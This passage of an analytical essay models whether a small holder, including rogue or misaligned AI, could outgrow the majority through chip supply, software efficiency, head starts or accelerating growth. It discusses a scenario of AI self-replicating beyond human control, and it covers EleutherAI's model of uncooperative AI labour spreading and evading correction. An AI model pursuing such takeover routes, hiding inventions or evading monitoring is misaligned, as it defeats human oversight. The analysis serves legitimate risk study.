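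After three years, the holder that started with 33,000 H100e would have about 290 million. At the current price of B300s, the chips alone would cost about $5 trillion. For comparison, analysts expect Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Chips will get cheaper, but the holder would be bidding against these five companies for them.

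### The limit set by new supply

Suppose that the stock grows by a factor G in a year. For every chip at the start of the year there are G at the end, of which G − 1 are new. If the small holder begins with a share s and obtains a fraction c of the new chips, then

next year's share = (s + c(G − 1)) / G

If c equals s, the share doesn't change. If c is larger, the share rises towards c, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of G each year:

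share after t years = c − (c − s) / G^t

The share can never exceed c. With G = 3 and c = 5%, a holder that starts with 0.1% has 3.4% after one year, 4.5% after two and 4.8% after three, and then gets gradually closer to 5%. If c varies from year to year, the share is a weighted average of the starting share and all the values of c so far, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The formula ignores chips that wear out. If both sides lose the same fraction of their old chips, the share approaches c sooner, but the limit is the same.

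| Fraction of new chips obtained | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.8% | 5% |
| 20% | 13% | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | 53% | 58% | 60% |

The starting share soon makes little difference. If the world's stock of chips triples every year, a holder that starts with 0.1% and gets 5% of new chips has 3.4% of the stock after one year. A holder that starts with 1% and gets the same share of new chips has 3.7%, and the two are almost level after three years. With that growth, two thirds of next year's chips don't exist yet, so a majority that owns 99.9% of today's chips has a much smaller lead than it seems to.

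The holder's growth rate is a very poor guide to its eventual share. In the 5% example, its chips multiply by 101 in the first year, by 4 in the second and by 3.2 in the third. Extrapolating from the first year would wrongly predict parity within months. The 101-fold growth comes entirely from the jump from 0.1% of the old chips to 5% of the new ones, which the holder can't repeat unless it gets a still larger share of the supply. If the world's stock starts at its mid-2026 size, the first year's growth would require about $56 billion worth of B300s.

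OpenAI's growth in 2025 is a real example of the same effect. Its computing power grew 4.5-fold, from about 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million, while the world's running chips grew from about 5 million H100e to 16 million. OpenAI therefore gained about 12% of the new capacity, and its share rose from about 8% to 11%. If it continues to get 12% of new capacity, its share will approach 12% without reaching it.

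To keep growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, a holder must take a larger share of new chips each year. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. They reach about 80% within five years, but to do so they would need 30% of new chips in the first year, then 40%, 53%, 71% and 95%. In the sixth year they would need more new chips than the whole world makes. Epoch AI concludes that the leading companies will slow down, dominate the industry, or both.

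To reach parity by buying chips, a holder must therefore obtain more than half of the new supply. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, a holder that starts with 0.1% needs a steady 53% of new chips to reach parity in three years, or 81% to reach it in one. If it instead multiplied its own chips by a constant factor each year to reach parity in three years, it would need 1.2% of new chips in the first year, 10% in the second and 77% in the third. Building its own factories could raise its share of new chips but would not remove the limit, because their output counts as part of the new supply.

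A holder that gets most of the new chips catches up faster when the world's stock grows quickly. With 60% of new chips, it reaches parity in about 1.6 years if the stock triples yearly, but needs almost ten years if the stock grows 20% a year. Growth may well slow, since investment in AI is already approaching 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks that once the leading companies have absorbed most of the supply, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

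A holder that can't get more than half of new chips can reach parity only by taking existing ones. Each chip it takes adds to its own total and reduces the majority's. If a holder with 0.1% took every chip Google owns, it would have about a quarter of the world's computing power, so to reach parity it would need the chips of several large owners at once.

The holder would also need to keep taking new chips, because when the stock is growing fast, control of the factories' output matters more than control of the chips already in use. Suppose a holder captures half of the world's chips but afterwards gets only 5% of new ones, while the stock triples every year. Its share falls to 20% after one year and 10% after two.

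### More from each chip

Better software can help a holder get more useful work from the chips it already has. If a small holder gets E times as much useful work from each chip as the majority does, the ratio of its total useful work to the majority's is E times the ratio of their chips. A holder with 0.1% of the chips needs E = 999 to match the majority's total, while one that has reached a supply limit of 5% needs E = 19.

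Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of this drop comes from better hardware and perhaps from lower profit margins, so the efficiency gain from software alone is smaller.

Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones quickly. This would help both the majority and the small holder and leave their effective shares unchanged. If the majority always adopts the small holder's methods after the same delay, E stays constant at the improvement made during that delay.

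Epoch AI measured one such delay in *Data Insights* and found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The table shows what a 6.5-month lead in efficiency would be worth at the slowest and fastest cost declines in the range.

| Yearly efficiency gain | E | Effective share with 0.1% of chips | Effective share with 5% of chips |
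|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.3 | 0.3% | 15% |
| 900-fold | 40 | 3.8% | 68% |

With 0.1% of chips, the small holder stays far from parity even at the fastest rate of cost decline. To reach parity, it would need a lead of about a year if costs fell 900-fold per year, and more than three years if they fell 9-fold per year. With 5% of chips, it could pass parity if the fastest cost declines came from software and the majority had none of the newer methods. Those are big assumptions, but if they hold, limiting a holder to 5% of chips would not limit its effective share to 5%.

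If the small holder stops finding new methods, its effective share is back to its share of chips six and a half months later. Its gain lasts only if it has used its lead to get more chips, for example by earning more from each chip and outbidding others for new supply. Even then, it must keep getting the larger share of new supply after its lead is gone to preserve that gain.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

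*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, an unofficial variation on *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which AI systems copy themselves without human control. Their population grows from about 100,000 instances in November 2026 to about a million by April 2027, which means it doubles every month and a half. At that pace, it would multiply by about 250 in a year, while the chip stock grows 2.6-fold.

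The rogue population's share of the world's AI chips depends on how much computing power each instance uses. If each uses one H100e, and the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the population holds about 0.2% of the stock in November and 1.4% in April. The population grows tenfold in those five months, but its share grows only about sevenfold because the stock also grows by half. The added instances would use the equivalent of about 4% of the chips sold in that time. If each instance needs eight H100e, the shares are 1.7% and 11%, and the added instances would use the equivalent of 31% of the chips sold.

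The scenario's author doesn't expect the growth to last. In a comment, the author says they at first thought the effects would probably be larger, but a model near human level at many tasks is too big for the rogue population to exceed "a few million instances at most". If the ceiling is three million, the population would reach it by about the end of June 2027, less than three months after passing a million.

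Three million instances would use half of the world's chips only if each needed about 14 H100e. At one H100e each, they would use 3.5% of the stock in mid-2027. If their number then stayed the same while the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, their share would fall to 1.3% by mid-2028. More efficient software could let more instances run on the same chips, but it would do the same for the majority's AI systems.

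November 2026 has passed, but there is only indirect evidence on the scenario's first number, 100,000 rogue instances. Polls that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents. This is slight evidence against a large, harmful rogue population in the months before November. However, the polls ended before November, covered one country, and measured people's experiences rather than the number of AI systems running. The results are consistent with 100,000 instances that most people never noticed, or with none.

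## An AI economy whose growth keeps accelerating

The world's stock of AI chips multiplies by about 2.6 each year, while the world economy grows by about 3%. Many researchers expect the rest of the economy to speed up once AI systems can do most human work, and some expect its growth rate to keep rising as it gets larger. In such an economy, a party's size could affect how fast it grows, an effect mostly left out of the calculations so far.

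### How output could turn into more workers

For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more of the ideas that raise output. Davidson points out that the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. This feedback stopped around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year since about 1900. AI could restore the feedback, because an economy can spend its output on more AI workers, which then produce more output and more ideas.

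*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes two ways AI could push economic growth above 30% a year. The simpler one needs no new technology. If an AI system that does the work of an average American costs $15,000, and the economy invests at least a fifth of its output, the AI workforce grows fast enough to push economic growth above 30%. The $15,000 figure depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation the human brain does.

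The other way adds research. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, but a larger economy can pay for more researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from US data that implies doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If doubling the capital stock, which now includes AI workers, also doubles output at any given level of technology, the two effects together multiply output by about 2.5. Growth is then superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger. This holds as long as doubling the capital stock multiplies output by more than about 1.6 before counting the extra research. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

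### Doubling times from decades to weeks

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts from official tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, assumes no new technology, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Physical output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

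*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* does this kind of calculation in more technical detail and gets a maximum continuous growth rate of 0.788 a year, a doubling every 10.6 months. It assumes that factories run at emergency levels, a humanoid robot costs $30,000, and one computer server can replace more than a hundred workers. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories run only as hard as they do now, the doubling time is just over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows for the time each industry needs to build factories and install equipment, which lowers the maximum rate to 0.68, a doubling every year.

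These are the speeds of an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry and robots. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and has very few robots, so Binder expects total output to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. A shortage of high-precision gears currently limits production to about 500,000 a year. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that limit in about two and a half years, unless gear makers expanded first.

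The automated part of the economy would itself start with a small share of resources. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, investors use some of the existing economy's output to start a sector in which robots build more robots and factories. The sector reinvests everything it produces and eventually dominates the economy. If it starts with 0.1% of all capital and doubles every year while the rest grows 3% a year, it will have as much capital as the rest of the economy in a little over ten years, even without further outside investment. Who controls this sector could therefore matter much more than who initially owns the rest of the economy.

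Better technology could speed up growth further. Forethought thinks it plausible that, at the limits of technology, factories and other physical capital could double within weeks. But energy may keep growth slower than that. A solar panel takes time to generate the energy needed to make another, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* argues that this delay would restrict the growth of any economy that relied on solar panels. If the delay were six months, solar capacity could double about every four months at best.

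### Economists who expect much less

Most economists don't expect growth to keep accelerating. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for US growth in 2050 was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than humans. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%.

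Some of them pointed out that businesses took decades to become more productive after adopting electricity and personal computers, and that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Others doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that the models' forecasts depend heavily on numbers economists can't measure well. If doubling all inputs slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually fades, and if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates without limit. The article also doubts that returns to research will stay as high as Erdil and Besiroglu assume. Finally, it argues that production needs consumers, since a pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows but people will eventually not want more pizza.

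Another obstacle is work that AI can't do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the whole economy, however quickly everything else improves. In one recent model, though, growth can still accelerate without limit if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. A similar condition applies to AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that progress accelerates only if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the supply of automated research labour. If people still have to do some essential tasks, those tasks limit growth and it slows.

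Binder's calculation avoids several of these objections because it assumes no research and measures physical output. An economy that builds machines to build more machines doesn't need many consumers either, but somebody has to want that growth. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would supply the motive. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* concludes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. But the economists in the survey still expected slow growth when asked to imagine robots that could do almost all industrial work, which suggests that the disagreement goes deeper.

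### How many doublings remain

A small holder with a proportional advantage p gains p − 1 relative doublings each time the majority doubles, so the number of doublings left matters more than their speed. If the majority can double only D more times, the small holder reaches parity only if

p ≥ 1 + log2((1 − s)/s) / D

Sunlight gives a rough idea of D. The blog Do the Math (2011) calculates that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would equal all the solar energy available at the Earth's surface in 400 years, after about 13 doublings, and the output of the entire Sun within 1,400 years, after about 46. Growth can continue longer if the economy gets more from each unit of energy, but a tenfold improvement adds only about three doublings. The hundred doublings in Lenski's flasks were possible only because the researchers kept discarding bacteria.

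| Starting share | 10 doublings left | 13 (sunlight on Earth) | 20 | 46 (the whole Sun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| 1% | 1.66 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 0.1% | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 0.01% | 2.33 | 2.02 | 1.66 | 1.29 |

The figures are the smallest values of p that lead to parity. D counts only the majority's doublings. At parity the small holder has as much as the majority, so the economy as a whole needs room for about D + 1 doublings.

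With an alignment tax of a fifth (p = 1.25), a small holder that started with 0.1% of resources would have about 0.9% when energy use reached the limit set by sunlight on Earth. If growth continued until the two sides used the Sun's whole output, the small holder would have about two thirds. A tax that is nearly harmless while growth is confined to Earth could therefore be disastrous if expansion continued into space.

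Work that AI can't do may stop growth much sooner. Binder considers the case in which people still have to do 5% of tasks. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from other work could do those tasks. He expects AI to be able to do them by then. If it never can, the majority has only 4.3 doublings left, and a small holder with 0.1% needs p = 3.3.

If the small holder has a fixed-gap advantage, which multiplies its ratio to the majority by the same number every year, how fast the doublings happen also matters. The next table shows the case where 13 doublings remain.

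| Growth of the majority | Time for 13 doublings | Yearly advantage needed from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year (economists' median with rapid AI progress) | 262 years | 1.03 |
| Doubles every 20 months (Binder, half reinvested) | 22 years | 1.38 |
| Doubles every year (Binder, all reinvested) | 13 years | 1.70 |
| Doubles every month | 13 months | 587 |

A fast-growing economy may therefore be unable to double enough times for the small holder to catch up. If the economists are right about growth, a small holder would need to grow only about 3% a year faster than the majority, but would have to do so for more than two and a half centuries.

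### When larger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson's 2025 analysis for Forethought of whether one country could outgrow the world uses an equation in which growth accelerates with size:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The country's growth rate is k times its current output. Each time output doubles, the growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. In the equation, output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY0), so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

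A country that starts out larger also starts out growing faster, so its lead widens. Suppose a majority with 99.9% of world output starts out growing at 3% a year. An isolated small holder with the other 0.1% then starts out growing at 0.003% a year. By the time the majority has doubled ten times, which takes about 33 years, the small holder has grown by only 0.1%, and its share of world output has fallen to about one in a million.

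Forethought also explains the effect as a lead in time. A country 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the larger country has 128 times its rival's output.

In this equation, doubling a party's size doubles its growth rate, which is a strong assumption. A more general version makes the amount a party adds each year proportional to its size raised to the power 1 + f, so its growth rate is

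a × size^f

The coefficient a sets how fast the party grows at a given size. With f = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. With f = 1, the equation is Forethought's. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures suggest an f of about 0.3 if doubling the capital at a given level of technology doubles output.

An isolated small holder gains share only if its growth rate is higher than the majority's. Its coefficient therefore has to exceed the majority's by a factor of more than

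((1 − s)/s)^f

| Starting share | f = 0 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3 | 9 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.6 | 4 | 10 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2.5 | 16 | 100 | 9,999 |

With f = 0.3, a holder with 0.1% of resources must grow eight times as fast as the majority would at the same size just to keep its share. An alignment tax would have to cut the majority's growth rate by about 87% to produce that gap. A 20% tax wouldn't be enough even with f = 0.1.

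A small holder that clears the threshold catches up quickly because its disadvantage shrinks as it grows. If f = 0.5 and its coefficient is 35 times the majority's, a holder with 0.1% of resources starts out growing 10% faster than the majority and reaches parity after about seven majority doublings. Parity would take a hundred doublings if its growth rate stayed only 10% higher throughout. If its coefficient is only 28 times the majority's, the holder starts out growing more slowly than the majority and falls further behind with every doubling. A retrospective on long-run growth published by Open Philanthropy describes a similar instability in the world economy, which could explode or collapse if its growth rate rises with its size.

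If f is negative, being small is an advantage, as it has been for poorer countries that caught up with richer ones. A holder with 0.1% would then gain share even if its coefficient were somewhat lower than the majority's. But it would need a coefficient at least as high as the majority's to reach parity, because its advantage disappears as it catches up.

### Trade and copying

Forethought argues that because countries trade, the size of a whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

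The US could conceivably reach that level. Britain's share of world output grew from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If the US economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would have about 72% of world output. The US and its allies already have slightly more than half. The same eightfold gain would take a small holder from 0.1% to only 0.8%, so breaking away from the world economy would still be a mistake for that holder if growth depended strongly on size.

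Forethought also considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. Advanced chips, for instance, can't be made without steps carried out in many countries. If a sudden end to trade cut output everywhere to a third, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, and could go on to outgrow the rest. It might even get a better trade deal by threatening to stop trading. The loss of trade would probably be far worse for a holder with 0.1% of world output, which might be unable to make chips at all, while the rest of the world would lose very little.

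If the small holder keeps trading and has access to the same technology as everyone else, its growth depends on the size of the whole economy, W. The small holder and the majority each grow at a rate equal to their own coefficient times W^f. Because W is the same for both, it cancels out of the ratio of their growth rates. The small holder then gains share with any coefficient above the majority's, and the threshold falls from 32 to 1 when f = 0.5. It again has an ordinary proportional advantage, and needs to reach parity before the economy stops doubling.

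Sharing can also be partial. If f is 0.5, but 0.4 of it comes from technology and markets that everyone shares, the small holder only has to overcome the remaining 0.1. From a share of 0.1%, it needs a coefficient about twice the majority's. Superexponential growth therefore protects the majority only if the majority can keep the small holder out of its markets and away from its inventions, and this protection weakens quickly as the small holder gains access.

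Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to its own argument. OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made it much easier for others to build similar systems, and companies that can buy access to an AI model can train their own models on its outputs. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the US. American AI companies would earn a lot by helping, say, German workers build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others copying its technology. It is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

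A misaligned AI system would face the same choice between income and secrecy. Selling its inventions would earn it money but show the majority what to copy. If it kept them secret, it would protect its advantage but have to grow mostly through its own production.

A small holder could also gain share without growing faster than its partners. Forethought imagines a hundred equal parties, of whom 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 form a smaller bloc and outgrow the other 25, and so on. A party that started with 0.1% and was in the winning bloc every time would roughly double its share with each split and hold about half of everything after nine splits. Each winning bloc would have to split again, which is one reason Forethought thinks countries might refuse to start the process.

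### What a head start is worth

In a reply to Davidson, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that Forethought's analysis underestimates the value of being first, because people copy technology at ordinary human speed. If a leader's AI systems make progress a hundred times faster than normal, a product that takes rivals a year to take apart and reproduce is obsolete long before they finish. At that speed, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. He also expects fewer leaks, since AI systems in a data centre would know the important secrets and hardly any humans would.

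If a party's resources double every T months and it starts growing t months before its rivals, the head start multiplies its resources by

2^(t/T)

Binder uses the same reasoning to argue that a country with a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly would have four times the production of an otherwise equal rival. The next table shows how much a six-month head start would help a small holder with 0.1% of resources if the majority barely grew during those six months and then grew as fast as the small holder.

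| Doubling time | Growth from a six-month head start | Share afterwards | Head start needed for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 0.14% | 10 years |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 0.4% | 2.5 years |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 6% | 10 months |
| 2 weeks | 8,192-fold | 89% | 20 weeks |

A head start can make up for a thousandfold difference in size only if it lasts about ten doublings. For a six-month lead to be enough, resources would have to double every 18 days. That is far faster than Binder's estimates, and close to the speeds that Forethought considers possible only at the limits of technology.

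Davidson replied that rivals would have AI systems too, which would help them copy the leader faster. He also thinks the leader would need the cooperation of companies such as ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. ASML could demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months and work with the second-placed AI company. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligent AI could buy such firms or find ways around them. Both agree that a six-month lead could be enormous in AI research. They disagree mainly about how soon that lead would produce factories and robots that double in number very fast.

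One of Kokotajlo's examples shows how much size still matters. He imagines that Israel has a six-month lead in AI and 5% of the world's computing power. He then withdraws the example because the US, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quickly, and he keeps the scenario only by assuming that the US still needs six more months. A holder with 0.1% would have far less computing power than Israel, so it would probably find a long lead even harder to keep.

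After further discussion, Davidson suggested that the most plausible way for a single company to overtake the rest of the world involves a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that at first double in number every month. Six doublings at that pace would give the company $16 trillion, still far below the rest of the world's $400 trillion. To overtake within six months, each doubling would have to take about 13% less time than the one before, even if the rest of the world did not grow. Davidson said he would still bet against this, though he found it more plausible than before.

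The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that a small AI system could grow past everyone else. Such a system would have to outgrow the whole world economy, in which a huge number of people and companies make improvements and learn from one another. Hanson does expect AI to speed up growth. Erdil and Besiroglu report that his 2001 model has the economy growing by about 40% a year after machines take over most work. But he thinks the gains would be spread widely, as they were when farming and industry transformed earlier economies.

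Hanson and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how long the majority takes to copy the small holder, compared with how long resources take to double. A holder starting at 0.1% needs about ten doublings to reach parity before the majority adopts its methods. One example of this delay is the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found for open-weight models. If resources double every year, the small holder's resources grow only 1.5-fold in 6.5 months, which supports Hanson. If they double every 20 days, 6.5 months is long enough to reach parity, which supports Kokotajlo. The comparison is rough, because copying a factory is different from copying an AI model, and faster AI could also shorten the delay.

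Another uncertainty is whether growth depends more on intelligence or on experience. Davidson first reasoned that companies learn to make better robots by making a lot of them. If so, once the rest of the world has AI as good as the leader's, it will gain more experience in its next doubling than the leader has ever had, and will soon have better robots. But smarter AI might learn much more from each robot, a possibility Davidson later gave more weight. That would let a small holder improve quickly without first becoming large.

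A lead of a given number of years also gives a smaller advantage once growth slows. A country that is 14 years ahead has 128 times its rival's output while both double every two years, but only about 1.5 times as much once growth falls back to 3% a year. Forethought therefore expects a leader to lose much of its advantage when technology reaches its limits, unless it has already used the lead to claim resources that others can't get later, such as most of the energy in the solar system.

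## A model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

Most of the small holders described so far start with a given share and have to enlarge it themselves. Misaligned AI might not have to, because the majority could keep producing more of it by mistake. In 2026, the AI research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model on its blog that includes both processes. David Johnston, the model's main author, wanted to estimate whether the AI systems that build later AI systems will keep helping people oversee and correct them.

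### What the model counts

The model divides the AI labour that goes into building future AI into two pools. Uncooperative labour is work that developers would object to if they had better tools for checking it, and cooperative labour is work they would accept. Each kind tends to produce successors that behave the same way. The uncooperative pool is the small share of the total.

EleutherAI classifies labour as cooperative or uncooperative by task rather than by system. A system that acts uncooperatively in 5% of its tasks adds 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool. An uncooperative share of 25% may therefore come from many systems with no common plan, rather than from one hostile AI that owns a quarter of the world's chips.

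The model assumes that the human labour that goes into building AI stays constant, and it measures AI labour in the same units. When the two are equal, removing the AI labour would roughly halve progress. EleutherAI calls this point "parity", which is different from parity between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour, since uncooperative labour could make up 1% or 99% of AI labour at that point. EleutherAI estimates that AI now speeds up human developers by about 20%, so AI labour starts at a fifth of human labour. It needs 2.3 doublings to equal human labour, which takes about a year if it doubles every five months.

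### A clock that runs on AI labour

The model's clock measures how much AI labour has grown, not how much time has passed:

σ = ln(A / A0)

A is total AI labour and A0 is its starting amount. The clock advances by 1 each time AI labour multiplies by e (about 2.72). This is called an e-fold, and it equals about 1.44 doublings.

When time is measured by the amount of AI labour, the speed of AI takeoff drops out of the equations. EleutherAI assumes that each pool produces new labour at a common speed, which can change over time in any way, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the current mix of labour and on how well developers can find and fix misbehaviour. The common speed affects both pools and the clock equally, so it cancels. Fast and slow takeoffs therefore give the same uncooperative share at the same amount of AI labour, but on different dates. This also means that any growth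 advantage in the model is a ratio between the pools' growth rates, not a fixed gap.

### Growth without leakage or correction

Suppose that cooperative labour never produces uncooperative labour by accident, that nobody corrects misbehaviour, and that human labour has become negligible. Let k be the relative propagation rate, meaning the amount of new uncooperative labour that a unit of uncooperative labour produces, divided by the amount of new cooperative labour that a unit of cooperative labour produces. For each e-fold of AI labour, the logarithm of the ratio of uncooperative to cooperative labour rises by about

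1.75 × (k − 1)

The 1.75 reflects two ways the mix changes. New labour joins the pools as AI labour grows, which contributes 1, and new models replace old ones, which contributes 0.75. EleutherAI chose 0.75 to match a major model release about every six months. Frequent replacement speeds up a takeover because the faster-propagating pool also gets more of the replacements.

With k = 1.3, the logarithm of the ratio rises by about 0.53 per e-fold. A 0.1% share has to raise it by 6.9 to reach half, which takes about 20 doublings of AI labour. (The rate falls slightly as the share grows, which adds about half a doubling.)

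| k | Doublings of AI labour from 0.1% to half | Doublings from 1% to half | Years from 0.1%, if AI labour doubles every five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never | never |
| 1.05 | 114 | 76 | 48 |
| 1.1 | 58 | 38 | 24 |
| 1.3 | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2.6 |

Human labour slows the rise of uncooperative AI labour. If everything people build is cooperative, uncooperative labour with k = 1.3 loses share until AI labour is more than 3.3 times human labour, and gains share after that. Starting from today's mix, in which people still do most of the work, its share takes about 31 doublings to rise from 0.1% to half.

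### Leakage

EleutherAI uses "leakage" to mean uncooperative labour that people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident. For instance, developers might overlook a flaw in their training data or misunderstand what a training method teaches. The model only includes leakage from cooperative to uncooperative labour, on the view that carelessness can make a system less cooperative but is unlikely to make it more so.

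Let L be the fraction of cooperative labour's new production that leaks, and let O be the fraction of new uncooperative labour that developers and cooperative systems correct. Suppose that k = 1, that O stays constant, that human labour is negligible, and that correction turns uncooperative labour into cooperative labour without destroying any. The uncooperative share then settles where it equals its part of new production, at

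(1 − O)L / (O + (1 − O)L)

EleutherAI's central estimates for today are a leakage rate of 6.2% and a corrected fraction of about 28%. With these values, the uncooperative share settles at about 14%. If it starts at 0.1%, it reaches 4.5% after one doubling of AI labour, 7.5% after two and 9.6% after three. It would rise almost exactly as fast from zero. An uncooperative pool that started at 0.1% and grew only by compounding, with k = 1.3, would need nearly 11 doublings to reach 4.5%.

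| Leakage rate | 10% corrected | 28% corrected | 50% corrected | 90% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 21% | 7% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 6.2% | 36% | 14% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 64% | 34% | 17% | 2% |

The table gives the share at which uncooperative labour settles. Without correction, that share is 100%, however small the leakage rate. At a leakage rate of 6.2%, uncorrected leakage takes uncooperative labour from 0.1% to half in about nine doublings. Compounding with k = 1.3 needs more than twice as many. When developers correct 28%, leakage can bring uncooperative labour to half only if the leakage rate is at least 39%.

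The share of AI chips behaves similarly, since a holder's share of the stock moves towards its share of new supply. But a chip buyer has to outbid others for new chips, while the uncooperative pool gains new labour through leakage without any effort.

Leaked labour has to reproduce to build up. In the full model, leakage keeps the uncooperative share near 5% if uncooperative labour produces no successors. EleutherAI therefore correctly concludes that the share can't pass 10% at the central leakage rate unless uncooperative behaviour compounds. But uncooperative labour only has to reproduce at a similar rate to cooperative labour, not a faster one, while leakage keeps adding to it.

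Correction also counteracts compounding. Without leakage, a small uncooperative pool gains share only if (1 − O)k is above 1. If developers correct 28% of uncooperative labour, k must be above 1.39, so a pool with k = 1.3 would shrink instead of taking over.

Takeoff speed could still matter if it changes the corrected fraction. In test results that Anthropic published for successive Claude models, known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. EleutherAI converts this into a rate per e-fold by assuming that AI labour doubles every five months. If AI labour instead doubled every month and developers still needed four months to halve a known problem, they would correct only about 10% of uncooperative labour. With the same leakage, the uncooperative share would settle at 36% instead of 14%. The claim that takeoff speed doesn't matter therefore holds only if correction speeds up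 as much as everything else does.

### The central run

EleutherAI starts its central run with an uncooperative share of 5%. Published tests and monitoring suggest that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of cases, and EleutherAI guesses that this is half of the actual rate. It derives the leakage rate of 6.2% by assuming that today's share is roughly stable, and it sets k to 1.

The share rises and settles near 25%. It passes 10% when there is about ten times as much AI labour as human labour, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal. It then grows slowly, passing 20% only when there is thousands of times as much AI labour as human labour, more than five years after the two are equal.

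The uncooperative share starts at only 5% because people still do about five sixths of the work of building AI. Some of their work also leaks into the uncooperative pool, but uncooperative AI labour initially does little to produce its own successors. As AI labour grows, the human contribution becomes negligible and the work uncooperative AI does to produce its successors matters more.

If the corrected fraction stayed at 28%, the uncooperative share would stop rising at about 14%. In the full model the fraction falls, because monitoring has to cover increasingly complex AI systems while uncooperative ones work to evade it. By the time the share reaches 25%, the fraction has fallen to about 19%. With that fraction, the simple formula gives a settling point of 21%. Most of the remaining difference between the formula and the full model comes from the assumption that correction destroys 70%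 of the labour it catches and converts only 30% into cooperative labour.

EleutherAI finds that lowering the starting share, or making human developers leak less, changes the early part of the central run but not the long-run result. Under pure compounding, a smaller starting share delays parity, but in this model a steady inflow soon makes up the difference.

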